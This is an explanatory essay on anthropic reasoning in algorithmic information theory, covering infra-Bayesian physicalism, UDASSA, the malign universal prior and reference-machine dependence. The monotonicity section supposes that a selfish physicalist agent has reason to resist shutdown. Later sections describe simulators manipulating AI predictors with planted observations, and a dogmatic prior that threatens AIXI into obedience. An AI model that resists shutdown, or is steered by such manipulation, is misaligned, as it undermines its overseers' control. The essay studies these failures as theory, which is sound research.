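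Infra-Bayesian physicalism moves part of the description length from the hypothesis to the agent. The agent needs its own source code in order to look for itself, but it uses the same code for every hypothesis, so the code's length doesn't affect their relative weights. If you rewrote the theory as an ordinary prior over observations, the description of that prior would have to include the source code. Kosoy and Appel conclude that an AIXI-type agent would initially give physicalism a very low probability and need a great deal of data to learn it.

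The theory also handles Hutter's string of all binary numerals without counting the bits needed to locate an observer in it. The string is the same whatever your program outputs, so nothing in it shows that it runs your program. A world that runs every program on every input does run yours, but Kosoy and Appel expect such a world to have little influence on your choices, because everything happens there whatever you do and all policies are therefore about equally good.

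### Why the number of copies makes no difference

Running a program a second time doesn't change which outputs are open. If a second physical bit in the example also copies the output, the bits are either 00 or 11. When they are 00, changing the output to 1 contradicts both bits instead of one, but α is still {0}, as it would be with a million copies.

A world with ten copies of you, all with the same history, therefore gets no more weight than a world with one. In the presumptuous philosopher problem, a theory gets no extra weight for containing a trillion observers who are all in the same state. Sleeping Beauty's two awakenings after tails are likewise one computation on one input. Copies with different experiences count separately, because a world that runs your program on both "red room" and "green room" differs from a world that runs it on only one of them.

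Kosoy defends the result by arguing that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms that run the same AI look like two copies. It is less clear how many copies there are if the servers are side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. She sees no general way to tell one copy from two, and concludes that a computation either exists or doesn't, perhaps with some probability.

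So one cannot explain the Born rule in this theory by counting identical observers in different branches of the universe. Kosoy instead builds the rule into the hypothesis. The outcomes of each measurable quantity have the Born probabilities, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the outcomes of different quantities are correlated. She told Filan that she had sketched a proof that the bridge transform then gives the usual predictions of quantum mechanics, but had worked out the details only for simple cases.

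### The monotonicity principle

The agent's goals are defined by a loss that depends only on which computations the world runs and on their outputs. For example, an agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which it can define a paperclip, and it then wants the world to run that model with many paperclips in it. A simulated paperclip is therefore as good as a steel one.

Kosoy and Appel found that their agents can never prefer that a computation not run, a result they call the monotonicity principle. It follows from the coin-toss case above, in which the agent couldn't rule out that the program was running. Suppose one program simulates a life of suffering, and the agent assigns a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. Another simulates a happy life, and the losses are reversed. The agent chooses whether to run each program, and it judges each choice by the worst case.

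| Program | Loss if the agent runs it | Worst loss if the agent leaves it alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering | 10 | 10, because it may be running anyway |
| Happy | 0 | 10, because it may not be running |

The agent has a reason to create the happy life but no reason to avoid creating the suffering one. It would run the suffering program for even a tiny benefit.

Kosoy explained to Filan that this uncertainty arises because any description of the world may be incomplete. Physicists might one day find something smaller than quantum fields, and it might be running programs that nobody knew about, including many suffering people. A finer description can reveal more programs, but it can't rule out a program that is already running according to the coarser description. The agent therefore always has to allow for the possibility that more programs are running than it knows of.

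For such an agent, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding another world, however terrible, never makes things worse. A selfish agent of this kind never objects to more copies of itself and regards its own death as the worst outcome, so it has a reason to resist being shut down. Most people don't have preferences like these. They can imagine worlds worse than nothing, and they would refuse to create a person only to torture him.

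Kosoy and Appel were unsure what to make of this and listed four possibilities, starting with the one they found most plausible:

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but human beings are not perfect physicalists, because evolution had no need to make them so.
2. Something is wrong with the mathematics.
3. An agent can never be sure that death is the end. People who prefer death to suffering may be acting on a prior that favours some kind of afterlife.
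4. We should accept the consequences.

They also argued that the practical harm might be small. They imagined an AI that learns what its user wants but follows the monotonicity principle. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but they thought anyone facing only those two options must already have made a terrible mistake. It might also create several separate worlds and judge the result by the best one, though they saw little reason for it to do so. They admitted they could have overlooked other failures.

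### Matolcsi's criticism

David Matolcsi argues that infra-Bayesianism itself causes the problem. He assumes only that torturing a large number N of perfect copies of a person in the same way is less than N times as bad as torturing one. He then imagines an agent that can create a person and torture him for a hundred years, and a child who will get an ice cream if the agent does so.

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed. As far as it knows, the insides of quarks could hold an enormous number of copies of this person suffering the same torture. One more copy then makes almost no difference. If the badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, for instance, and there are already 10^12 of them, another adds about half a millionth as much as the first. The agent doesn't assume that the quarks also contain copies of the child with the ice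 cream, because that would be good, so it accepts the offer.

An ordinary Bayesian in a very large universe might also expect many copies of both events. But Matolcsi sees no reason for such an agent to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so the agent would refuse.

An infra-Bayesian could avoid the result by counting every copy of the tortured person in full, but not within Kosoy and Appel's theory, which gives additional copies no weight. Matolcsi's argument applies to the theory for the same reason that the presumptuous philosopher problem doesn't.

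Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent allows for the possibility that anything at all is being simulated somewhere. Her theory allows for this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a finer description of the world. She conjectures that this behaviour matters for learning but doesn't know whether it is necessary. She added that she was proposing a research direction, not calling for anyone to build an AI on these assumptions now.

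Kosoy's reply shows that infra-Bayesianism alone doesn't imply the principle. But an agent that assumes the worst about the parts of the world it can't see needs some limit on what they might contain, and her reply doesn't provide one.

### Ogren's non-monotonic version

In April 2025 Ogren published a version without the monotonicity principle, and credited Kosoy with the mathematics. He calls the original bridge transform "liberal" and introduces a "conservative" one. Of the weightings that the liberal transform allows, the conservative one keeps only the maximal ones, meaning those in which no set α can be enlarged without breaking the conditions. A larger α leaves more outputs open, so the maximal weightings are those in which the world runs as little computation as possible. Further steps restore the closure and convexity that the theory requires.

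When the physical bit copies the output, the conservative transform gives the same result as before, because {0} was the only option. When the bit is a coin toss, the transform keeps {0, 1} and drops {0}, so the agent can now be sure that the world does not run the program. The loss from leaving the suffering program alone is now 0 instead of 10, provided that nothing in the agent's hypothesis depends on the program's output, so the agent has a reason not to run it.

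Ogren also defines what the transform should produce, a computationalist hypothesis, as a set of weightings over pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions. The true list of outputs must be in α, and if the hypothesis allows one list in α to be the true one, it must allow all the others in α. An agent therefore can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world computes it. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis and can produce every one of them, including those in which particular programs don't run. He also proves that mixing computationalist hypotheses gives another one. He regards these results as only weak evidence that the definition is natural.

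Under the original liberal transform, making a hypothesis more precise never adds possibilities to the result. The revised, conservative transform doesn't have this property. Ogren gives a counterexample with a single physical state and a program whose output is 1 or 2. If the hypothesis allows everything, α is {1, 2} and the agent is sure that the program isn't running. If a more precise hypothesis allows only output 1, α becomes {1} and the program counts as running, so learning the output leads the agent to a conclusion it had ruled out.

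Kosoy and Appel considered almost the same change in 2021. They called it a "cheap" escape from monotonicity and rejected it because they expected that breaking this property would damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren doesn't show that this expectation was wrong. He names learning as the largest gap in the theory, since nobody has proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent of either kind. A regret bound limits how much more an agent loses than it would if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

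Ogren also hopes for a list of reasonable requirements that only one bridge transform could satisfy. Without such a list, whether a world runs a program can depend on the choice of transform. In the coin-toss case, the answer is "possibly" under the liberal transform and "no" under the conservative one.

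## Whether the shortest locating program finds an observer

Kosoy and Appel's agent does not need an address, but UDASSA and Hutter's rule do. Both assume two things about the shortest program for your experience. The first is that the program computes a world and extracts your experience from it. The second is that it does these two jobs in separate parts of its code, so that you can hold the world program fixed and compare locating programs. Supporters of UDASSA have published little argument for either assumption.

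### Does the program compute a world?

Finney defended the two-part form by arguing that it takes fewer bits than listing an experience directly. The Mandelbrot set, for example, is an endlessly detailed figure generated by a one-line formula. A program can reproduce a close-up of the figure from the formula and the close-up's coordinates, which takes far fewer bits than a list of the pixels. Experience may compress in the same way. But the universal prior includes every program that prints your experience, not only those that list it directly or simulate a world.

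Another argument, from common sense, relies on two meanings of "simplest". Its premises are that the simplest explanation of our experience seems to be that we are observers in an external world, and that Solomonoff's method favours the simplest explanation. The conclusion is that the programs with the most weight should compute such a world. In the second premise, "simplest" means having the shortest program on the reference machine, which need not be true of the explanation that strikes people as simplest. If the first premise is instead read as a claim about program length, it assumes the conclusion.

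The convergence theorem for Solomonoff's method concerns predictions, and a program could predict correctly without computing the world its predictions are about. This weakens the argument that, even without an appeal to simplicity, the method would find an observer in a world because we are in fact such observers and the method converges on the truth.

Some readers got the two-part picture from Christiano's 2011 posts. He later said in conversation that he doesn't endorse it in a straightforward sense, and one listener complained that they had based a whole worldview on a misreading.

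### Can the same code do both jobs?

A locating program can simply follow the world program, but a combined program that uses some of its code twice might be shorter. Suppose a world program has 1,000 bits and its world has 2^1000 numbered places. A typical place has an address of about 1,000 bits. But one place's number is the world program itself, read as a binary numeral, so the short instruction "go to the place whose number is the code you have just run" is enough to locate it. If the instruction takes 20 bits, that place has 2^980 times the weight of a typical one. Rewriting the world program as different code of the same length would give the advantage to a different place without changing the physics.

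A standard theorem limits how much such tricks can save. Let φ be the whole history of the world, a your experience and q* the shortest program for φ. Up to a constant,

$$K(\varphi, a) = K(\varphi) + K(a \mid q^*)$$

The left side is the length of the shortest program that prints both the history φ and the experience a. The right side is the length of the shortest world program plus the length of the shortest program that derives a from it. Any program that computes φ on the way to a could also print φ with a few more instructions for recognising it among its intermediate results. One program that does both jobs therefore can't be much shorter than two separate programs, provided that the locating program may read the world program as well as the world.

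So if the shortest program computes our world, treating the two parts separately is fairly safe. The theorem doesn't show that this is safe for a program that computes only the fragments of a world that you see.

### One world program for everything

One proposal makes the division trivial by giving every hypothesis the same world program, which runs all possible programs, as in Hutter's multiverse. Hypotheses then differ only in their locating programs, so learning about the world means only learning where you are. Another day, another country, another branch of the quantum universe and a world like Tolkien's Middle-earth are all places in the world program's output, and no observation shows that any of them is unreal.

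As Hutter found, this changes the total lengths by only a constant. The proposal differs from his in how it weights places. It would give more weight to an experience that occurs at steps of the universal program that come early or have a short description. On this view, you see orderly images on your screen more often than noise because those images occur at such steps.

A step can have a short description but come very late, as step number 2^1,000,000 does. Favouring early steps would also count against universes that take a long time to compute. Ours seems to be one of them, since nobody knows a fast way to simulate quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer.

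The instruction "simulate a world, then find me" can also be shortened to "produce me", but it is not obvious what counts as producing you. If someone begins a sentence with "I'm from" and you try to predict the next word, a prior over bare strings probably favours "Nuuk" over "California" because it is shorter, although you are much more likely to hear "California". To get a sensible answer, you have to apply the prior to programs that produce you hearing the sentence. You then need a bridge rule, which specifies which outputs count as your hearing it.

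### Points, observers and causal systems

Even if both assumptions hold, we can't get an answer from UDASSA without knowing what kind of locating program is shortest. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. After heads, the world contains 10 identical people who each fill one unit of volume, and after tails it contains 90 who each fill two. Either way, the world also contains 90 clocks and has a total volume of 1,000 units. The two world programs are equally long.

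A locating program might select a point in space and print the experience of whoever is there. It might instead select from a list of observers, or from a list of causal systems that includes the clocks. In each case, extra bits specify the selection, so each item on a list of n gets 1/n of the weight, and only selections that yield your experience count.

| The program selects | Weight after heads | Weight after tails | Probability of heads |
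|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A point in space | 10/1,000 | 180/1,000 | 1/19 |
| An observer | 10/10 | 90/90 | 1/2 |
| A causal system | 10/100 | 90/180 | 1/6 |

Self-sampling gives heads a probability of 1/2 here, and self-indication gives it 1/10. People who hope that UDASSA will agree with one of these rules are in effect guessing which kind of locating program is shortest.

A rough calculation suggests that a program locating a point in space by its coordinates may well be shorter than one locating a person by listing objects. A human body fills about one part in 10^82 of the observable universe, so selecting a point inside it takes about 270 bits. Hutter's address, which uses lists of stars, planets and people, takes 111 bits, but the program must also define a star, a planet and a person. It is shorter overall only if those definitions fit in about 160 bits, or 20 bytes, which is very little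 for all three. This compares only two of the countless possible methods.

Someone who doesn't know which program is shortest could divide their belief among several. If they give each program in the table an equal chance, the probability of heads is about 24%. That figure is little more than a guess, because nothing justifies splitting belief evenly among these three kinds of program or leaving out all the others, though an even split is a natural default among identical people.

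### Why you are not a quark

In the language of physics, the shortest locating programs pick out basic constituents rather than people. A world program already has to define its basic constituents, so a locating program needs few bits to print the history of the first quark on some list. To print your experience, it has to define something like an observer, for which physics has no short expression. It can't read a fixed set of coordinates, because a person moves around and keeps exchanging atoms with the surroundings. If the shortest programs have the most weight, it is puzzling that you are a person rather than a quark.

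A follower of UDASSA can reply that you already know you have human sense data. No program that prints a quark's history matches those data, so the only programs worth comparing are those that print a human experience. This reply is fair, and self-sampling and self-indication also assume that you are an observer. But it has the same effect as Finney's restriction to patterns of similar complexity, and it gives up on using the prior to explain why you are an observer.

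Alternatively, "observer" may have a shorter description than it seems to, perhaps as a particular kind of source of causal influence. The evidence for this would be that you are an observer. But if a theory led you to expect a quark's history and you found a human life instead, that should lower your confidence in the theory as well as change your estimate of the program's length.

Kosoy raises a similar puzzle in a story about a being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being soon works out the laws of that world, but they don't explain why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. In a hypothesis that consists of those laws and an address, this is an arbitrary fact that takes extra bits to specify. The being finds a hypothesis that seems to explain this fact, namely that somebody in a simpler universe is simulating this world from the being's point of view.

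### Agents who make their output easy to locate

The story illustrates an argument that Christiano published in 2016 and that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out at length. The universal prior does not penalise running time, so a very short program can run a universe with simple laws for as long as it takes intelligent life to evolve. The inhabitants might discover how simple their laws are, and realise that some short programs run their universe and apply a rule for reading bits from it. They could then put a simulation of someone else's observations where such a rule would read it.

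Anyone in our universe who predicted with the universal prior would give some weight to these programs. The programs would keep their weight as long as the simulated observations matched the real ones. The inhabitants could then make a false prediction when it served their purposes.

To compare this hypothesis with the ordinary one, let q and s be the ordinary world program and locating program. Let q′ be the program for the other universe, s′ the rule for reading it, and c the number of bits needed to single out your data from everything else the inhabitants write. Their hypothesis has more weight when

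$$|q'| + |s'| + c < |q| + |s|$$

The other universe may have simpler laws than ours, and its inhabitants can also reduce the number of bits needed to specify a location by choosing a place that a short rule can read. The ordinary locating program, by contrast, has to find one camera or brain among many and decode its contents.

Xu guesses that 16 bytes could hold the rules of the Game of Life (a simple cellular automaton), a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves, and a rule for reading one cell. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By contrast, he thinks it takes at least a million bytes to specify that somebody is using a particular version of the prior to make an important decision. The inhabitants could lower c by concentrating on such decisions and on reference machines that favour their universe. Xu's rough estimates imply that this would increase the weight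 by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits. But the comparison depends on c itself, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

Müller's reason for not betting on being a Boltzmann brain is that a switch away from the record so far takes extra bits. This reason seems to count against the argument. Xu replies that the program doesn't have to contain the switch, because the switch follows from the goals of the inhabitants, who evolve without further instructions.

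Another objection is that the inhabitants can't control the places that are simplest to read. A rule that reads one cell of the Game of Life from the beginning outputs many bits before there is any life. Christiano answers that the ordinary hypothesis has the same difficulty, since it has to start reading one particular camera at one particular time. The inhabitants need only a rule simpler than that one.

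Michael Cohen doubts that the inhabitants could know where to write. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he points out that their universe is the same whichever rule is used to read it, so no experiment can reveal the rule. His example is a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might print a 0, a 1 or nothing. That makes 3^80 possible rules, and the inhabitants have no reason to prefer one over another.

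Christiano replies that they don't have to find the right rule. They can write in many places and ignore the rules they can't influence. They succeed if more of the possible rules read their messages than read a camera that someone on Earth built for other reasons. He concedes that the camera comes earlier in history, in a world with less going on, but he thinks this matters little. Neither he nor Cohen calculates how many rules would read each one.

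The inhabitants might also have better uses for their resources, but Christiano notes that a civilisation could use fewer resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which lowers the weight of its hypothesis by just 7 bits. Civilisations with opposed aims might cancel each other out, but Xu expects the simplest one to dominate on any given reference machine, because weight falls quickly as length increases.

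*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the more basic problem that no program can compute the universal prior, so nobody inside a program can use it or simulate anyone else using it. The argument therefore has to be about people who use approximations.

In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior to any reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses, states them in terms of its own inputs, and is intelligent enough to work out what other universes are likely to contain. She attributes it to bridge rules. As she told Filan, the ordinary hypothesis needs a complex rule to get from physics to a camera's pixels, while simulators can write their output in something as easy to describe as the spins of electrons. If this saves 100 bits, the simulation hypothesis becomes 2^100 times more likely relative to the ordinary one.

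An infra-Bayesian physicalist doesn't penalize hypotheses for the length of a bridge rule, so simulators can't gain weight by offering a shorter one. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, because none would privilege its own viewpoint. She adds that some other agents might discover physicalism for themselves. AIXI could not, because it is uncomputable and so has no finite source code to look for, but an agent might if it had access to a computer that could run a short version of its own code.

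Her diagnosis depends on bridge rules being long. If they are, UDASSA has the same problem as Solomonoff's method, because both use the same prior. Most of your measure could then come from programs that find a record somebody prepared in another universe, rather than from programs that find you on Earth.

### A mind run under encryption

A locating program might find the right computer but be unable to read the mind running on it. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them. The results are also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read them. Jessica Taylor (2025) asks in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* what happens if the data are a conscious mind.

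Taylor assumes that an ordinary computer program can be conscious. She sees no reason for its consciousness to stop if someone encrypts the program and keeps the key beside the computer. Anyone could decrypt the output and might find, for example, a paper on consciousness. Moving the key one centimetre away should make no difference, and enough such moves would put it a light year away. Destroying it there should make no difference either, since nothing that happens there can immediately affect the computer.

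The encrypted mind then has experiences that nobody could work out from the physical state of the world in a feasible time. Taylor sees three possibilities:

- Even complete knowledge of reality would not allow anyone to work out the mind's contents efficiently.
- The reality underlying physics can compute more efficiently than physics allows.
- Reality contains information that physics leaves out.

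She favours the last two but doesn't choose between them. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified version of the same kind of encryption to argue for the opposite conclusion, that no computer algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular typical human.

Taylor's three possibilities are all about efficiency, which description length ignores. Suppose the key has k bits. A locating program can include the key, at a cost of k bits. It can also try every key in turn until the decrypted data pass a test for being a mind. The instructions for trying the keys are short, so if the test takes t bits, encryption raises the locating cost by at most about

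$$\min(k, t)$$

bits, plus a constant. The test may not need to be elaborate, because a wrong key normally produces what looks like noise. A computer that tried 10^18 keys per second would need about ten trillion years to go through every 128-bit key, but the universal prior doesn't count the time. Including a 128-bit key could still be cheaper than describing the test. For a key of a million bits, the search would probably be cheaper.

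Destroying the key adds little to the length of the locating program. The program takes the world's whole history as input, so it can include a second address and read the key from a time before it was destroyed.

In a comment on her post, Taylor says she cares about efficiency because the process that produces her experiences is probably fairly efficient, and she compares this to the motivation for the speed prior. In the version Xu describes, the speed prior adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length. Trying 2^k keys then adds about k bits if the search takes up most of the running time, which is no better than including the key in the program. But if simulating the universe has already taken far more than 2^k steps, the search adds almost nothing even under the speed prior.

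A search can't succeed if the key is completely random and as long as the data, because every message of that length can then be produced from the encrypted data with some key. Every possible mind therefore passes the test under some key. So the program has to include the key, which takes as many bits as listing the mind's states directly.

Taylor mentions a familiar objection to the idea that computers can be conscious, which is that one can interpret a rock as running almost any computation. Interpreting a rock as your mind would take a key of this kind, so a program that found you in the rock would be no shorter than one that printed your experience without computing a world.

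## Dependence on the reference machine, and uncomputability

The number of bits needed to locate an observer depends on the reference machine, because an instruction that takes one bit on one machine can take thousands on another. Hutter holds that the machine's details typically don't affect his conclusions. The usual justification is the invariance theorem, which limits how much an object's description length can differ between two universal machines.

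### The invariance theorem

Call the machines U and V. Since U can simulate every other computer, some string of bits, called an interpreter, makes U treat the rest of its input exactly as V would. Let c be the length of the shortest such interpreter. If you put it in front of V's shortest program for an object x, then U prints x, so

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

If an interpreter of d bits makes V behave like U, the same inequality holds with the machines swapped and d in place of c. Neither c nor d depends on x.

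The interpreter converts all of V's programs for x, not just the shortest, so U's universal prior gives x at least 2^−c times the weight that V's prior gives it. This property is called dominance. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states it for any machine T, universal or not, with the length of T's code in place of c. Finney relied on dominance to defend the universal distribution, but V's prior also dominates U's, so dominance gives no reason to prefer either prior. The guaranteed fraction can also be tiny. If c is 100, U's prior may give an observer-moment 10^30 times less weight than V's does.

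### How far the odds can shift

Suppose you might be at either of two locations, a and b, and let Δ be the number of extra bits it takes to locate b. The odds in favour of a are then 2^Δ to 1. Changing the machine can lengthen one description by up to d bits and shorten the other by up to c bits, so

$$|\Delta_V - \Delta_U| \le c + d$$

and the odds can change by a factor of up to 2^(c+d). With interpreters of 100 bits in each direction, that is 2^200, or about 10^60. Two people whose addresses both take 111 bits on U, which is Hutter's figure for a person on Earth, might have addresses of 11 and 211 bits on V. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) arrives at the same limit for the weight of a single hypothesis, a factor of 4^c when the two machines' lengths differ by at most c bits.

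A hundred bits is not a pessimistic figure. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects several estimates. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, but expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, which hardly matters for the complexity of *War and Peace*. Leonid Levin replied that description lengths often appear as exponents, where only tens of bits are tolerable. He thought that one version of his own machine might achieve this, but nobody seems to have used it since. John Tromp later compressed a universal machine to 425 bits. Bauwens and colleagues put the constants for practical programming languages at 10,000 to 100,000 bits, judging by the Pascal interpreters that once fitted into a few kilobytes.

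The formula gives only the largest possible shift, and two sensible machines might agree closely about most pairs of people. But a rigged machine can come very near the limit. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller takes an ordinary machine and a string of a million random bits. He defines a new machine that prints the string if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the new machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is universal, yet it gives the string a weight of more than 1/2, while the ordinary machine gives it about 2^−1,000,000.

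The reference machine can be chosen to shorten a particular address in the same way. If the input 0 locates one chosen person, Alice, and every other locating program begins with a 1, Alice's address shrinks from 111 bits to one, everyone else's grows to 112, and she has about 10^33 times the weight of her neighbour. An interpreter for this machine, written for the original one, needs to contain little more than Alice's old address. The choice of machine can also determine whether the shortest locating program selects points in space or people from a list.

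### Why the constant fades in prediction

Defenders of Solomonoff's method answer that the data eventually outweigh the constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof. Charge a predictor for surprise as Hutter does, at −log₂ p bits for an event to which it gave probability p. Its total charge for a sequence x is then −log₂ of the probability it gave to x as a whole. A universal predictor ξ mixes many hypotheses, and hypothesis i has weight w(i). Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes the term w(i)μᵢ(x), where μᵢ(x) is the probability of x under hypothesis i,

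$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu_i(x) - \log_2 w(i)$$

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis i in it by at most −log₂ w(i) bits, however long the sequence. If w(i) is 2^−K, the excess is at most K bits. An interpreter of 1,000 bits raises this limit by 1,000 bits in total, or a thousandth of a bit per observation over a million observations. Solomonoff's error bound for sequences without randomness has the same form, limiting the number of wrong predictions to a multiple of the sequence's description length (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

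They add that the bound guarantees nothing about the first m predictions if the shortest program for the sequence has more than m bits. A constant of a thousand bits therefore matters for Sleeping Beauty, who bets once or twice on a coin, though a physicist with a billion measurements can ignore it.

### Why it remains for identical observers

More data would not help Beauty either. If two observers have had exactly the same experience D, then each location predicts D equally well, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they started:

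$$\frac{P(a \mid D)}{P(b \mid D)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} \times \frac{P(D \mid a)}{P(D \mid b)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} \times 1$$

A lifetime of shared experience changes nothing. All that remains is the ratio of the prior weights, and the machine sets that ratio.

The two observers cannot settle which machine to use by opening their doors and reading the room numbers. A machine favouring room 1 will have predicted well for the person in room 1 and badly for the person in room 2. Combining these results requires deciding how much weight to give each person, which the choice of machine was supposed to determine.

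Changing the reference machine changes description lengths by at most a constant, which matters much less for Hutter's use of description length than for UDASSA. Kepler's model needs a shorter table of corrections than Ptolemy's, and the saving grows with every night of observation until it exceeds any constant. UDASSA's comparison between two copies of one person has no term that grows in this way.

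Müller's later theory, which starts from your present state, has a similar difficulty. *Law without law* (2017), an earlier presentation of the theory, proves the invariance inequalities and then fixes an arbitrary universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the theory predicts only what holds on every machine. For example, as a run of 1s gets longer, the probability of another 1 approaches certainty on any machine. But if Freya is about to wake in a blue room or a green one, she needs a probability for a single event, and different machines can give very different probabilities. On this reading, the theory therefore predicts nothing about the colour she will see.

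### Bad priors for agents that act

Leike and Hutter found that the defence also fails for AIXI, which chooses actions as well as predicting. They proved this by constructing two harmful universal priors.

The indifference prior concerns an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Every program on the rigged machine begins with m extra bits, which the machine uses to flip or keep the agent's actions before passing them to an ordinary environment. All 2^m settings of these bits have equal weight, so the environment in effect receives random actions whatever the agent does, and every policy looks equally good.

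A dogmatic prior can make an agent obey any policy that can be programmed. It gives half its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy but permanently stops giving rewards once it disobeys. A much smaller weight, ε/2, goes to the ordinary universal mixture. Both make the same predictions while the agent obeys, so no observation is evidence against the threat. The agent keeps obeying as long as its expected average reward under the ordinary mixture, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above ε. For example, if the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, the agent does worse than someone who guesses at random. With ε at 1/1,000, the dogmatic reference machine can simulate the ordinary one with an interpreter of only 10 bits.

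An obedient AIXI and a pair of identical observers both can't update their priors, because nothing they see bears on the question. AIXI could find out by disobeying once, and Leike and Hutter discuss agents that make themselves explore. Identical observers have no such experiment, because whatever one does, the other does too, with the same result.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller's rigged machine looks unnatural, and he tried to define that unnaturalness mathematically. The rigged machine can simulate the ordinary one using one bit, while the ordinary machine needs a million bits to simulate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that other machines need long programs to simulate.

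He imagined a random walk among all universal machines. Once a machine has read one bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, the walk moves to either with equal probability. If only one does, the walk follows that bit. A machine's naturalness would be the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

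Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist. He constructed an infinite sequence of universal machines in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of following the sequence forever and never returning to it.

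The method does work for some restricted collections of machines. But if you relabel the outputs of every machine in such a collection by a computable rule, you get another collection that works just as well. Müller compares this to two physicists recording the state of a box of gas. One lists the particles' positions first and the other lists their velocities first, and neither order is the right one. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, but the point about relabelling is general, and calling one labelling simpler than another already requires a measure of simplicity.

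Averaging over universal machines doesn't avoid the choice of a reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the machines and finds that the resulting mixtures are the same class of priors that single machines produce, so choosing the weights in effect means choosing a single machine.

### Living with the choice

A reference machine whose basic instructions match the laws of physics would shorten the world program, but it would not determine how long each address is. If a program numbers places outward from an origin, places near the origin get shorter numbers. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so they don't specify an origin.

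*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. Anyone may still use another language if they count the bits of its interpreter. This is a sensible way to keep hidden constants small and public. But on the existence reading of measure, UDASSA needs the choice of machine to make some people more real than others, and a convention cannot do that. Leike and Hutter consider admitting only machines that have short interpreters to and from an agreed one, but observe that the agreed machine must still be chosen. A limit of a few hundred bits would probably also admit the machine that favours Alice.

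Others accept that the choice of machine is subjective. In the discussion of *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano said he had no idea how to choose and that it wasn't clear why a good argument for one choice should exist. According to Sterkenburg, mainstream Bayesians treat every prior this way, as a statement of assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. If measure is how much a person cares about something, the machine is part of that person's values. For someone who wants to test cosmological theories, though, Azhar and colleagues' complaint about weights that protect a theory from refutation applies here too, since a physicist could choose the machine after seeing the data.

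It is safest to rely only on large differences in description length. If the interpreters between all the acceptable machines have at most 100 bits, then whenever two descriptions differ by more than 200 bits on one machine, the same one is shorter on all of them. Leuenberger's comparison of a randomly assembled mind-state with one that physics produces holds on every acceptable machine, because the gap is about 10^16 bits. The result can depend on the machine when comparing people with addresses of 111 bits, and also in UDASSA's treatment of Sleeping Beauty, where a single bit separates the answers 1/2 and 1/3.

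### Upper bounds without lower bounds

Even after the machine is fixed, no algorithm can compute the description length K(x) for every x. You can approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel. Whenever one of them prints x and halts, its length is an upper bound, and the lowest bound found so far drops as shorter programs finish. But you can't in general tell when the bound has reached K(x), because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x and halt.

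Lower bounds are much harder to obtain. Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system that proves only truths has a limit L, and it can never prove that a particular string's description length exceeds L. Suppose that the axioms, a proof checker and instructions for searching through proofs take 10,000 bits. With about 22 more bits to specify the number 11,000, they form a program that searches for a proof that some string needs more than 11,000 bits, and prints the first such string it finds. If the search succeeded, a program of about 10,022 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than 11,000, so the search never succeeds. Bauwens and colleagues state the general result that any computable method for producing correct lower bounds has a maximum it can't exceed.

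Chaitin's argument also applies to programs that locate a place in a world, since the search program it uses can ignore the world it receives as input. In a world with 2^1,000,000 places, counting shows that nearly all of them take close to a million bits to locate, but nobody can prove this of any particular place.

The theorem allows proofs of small lower bounds. Someone might in principle prove that no program shorter than 100 bits locates you. But the proof would have to eliminate up to 2^100 programs, including those that run forever, so in practice nobody can prove even this bound.

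To show that locating one observer takes fewer bits than locating another, you need an upper bound on the number of bits for the first and a lower bound for the second. The length of Hutter's address, with the necessary definitions added, would be an upper bound. It shows that your weight is at least a certain amount, but not that anyone else's is less.

### What approximation can do

Sterkenburg presents an argument, due to Hilary Putnam, that any computable replacement for the universal prior must fail on some sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence, so it has a perfectly regular pattern, yet the predictor never learns it. A predictor that can match every computable predictor therefore cannot itself be computable.

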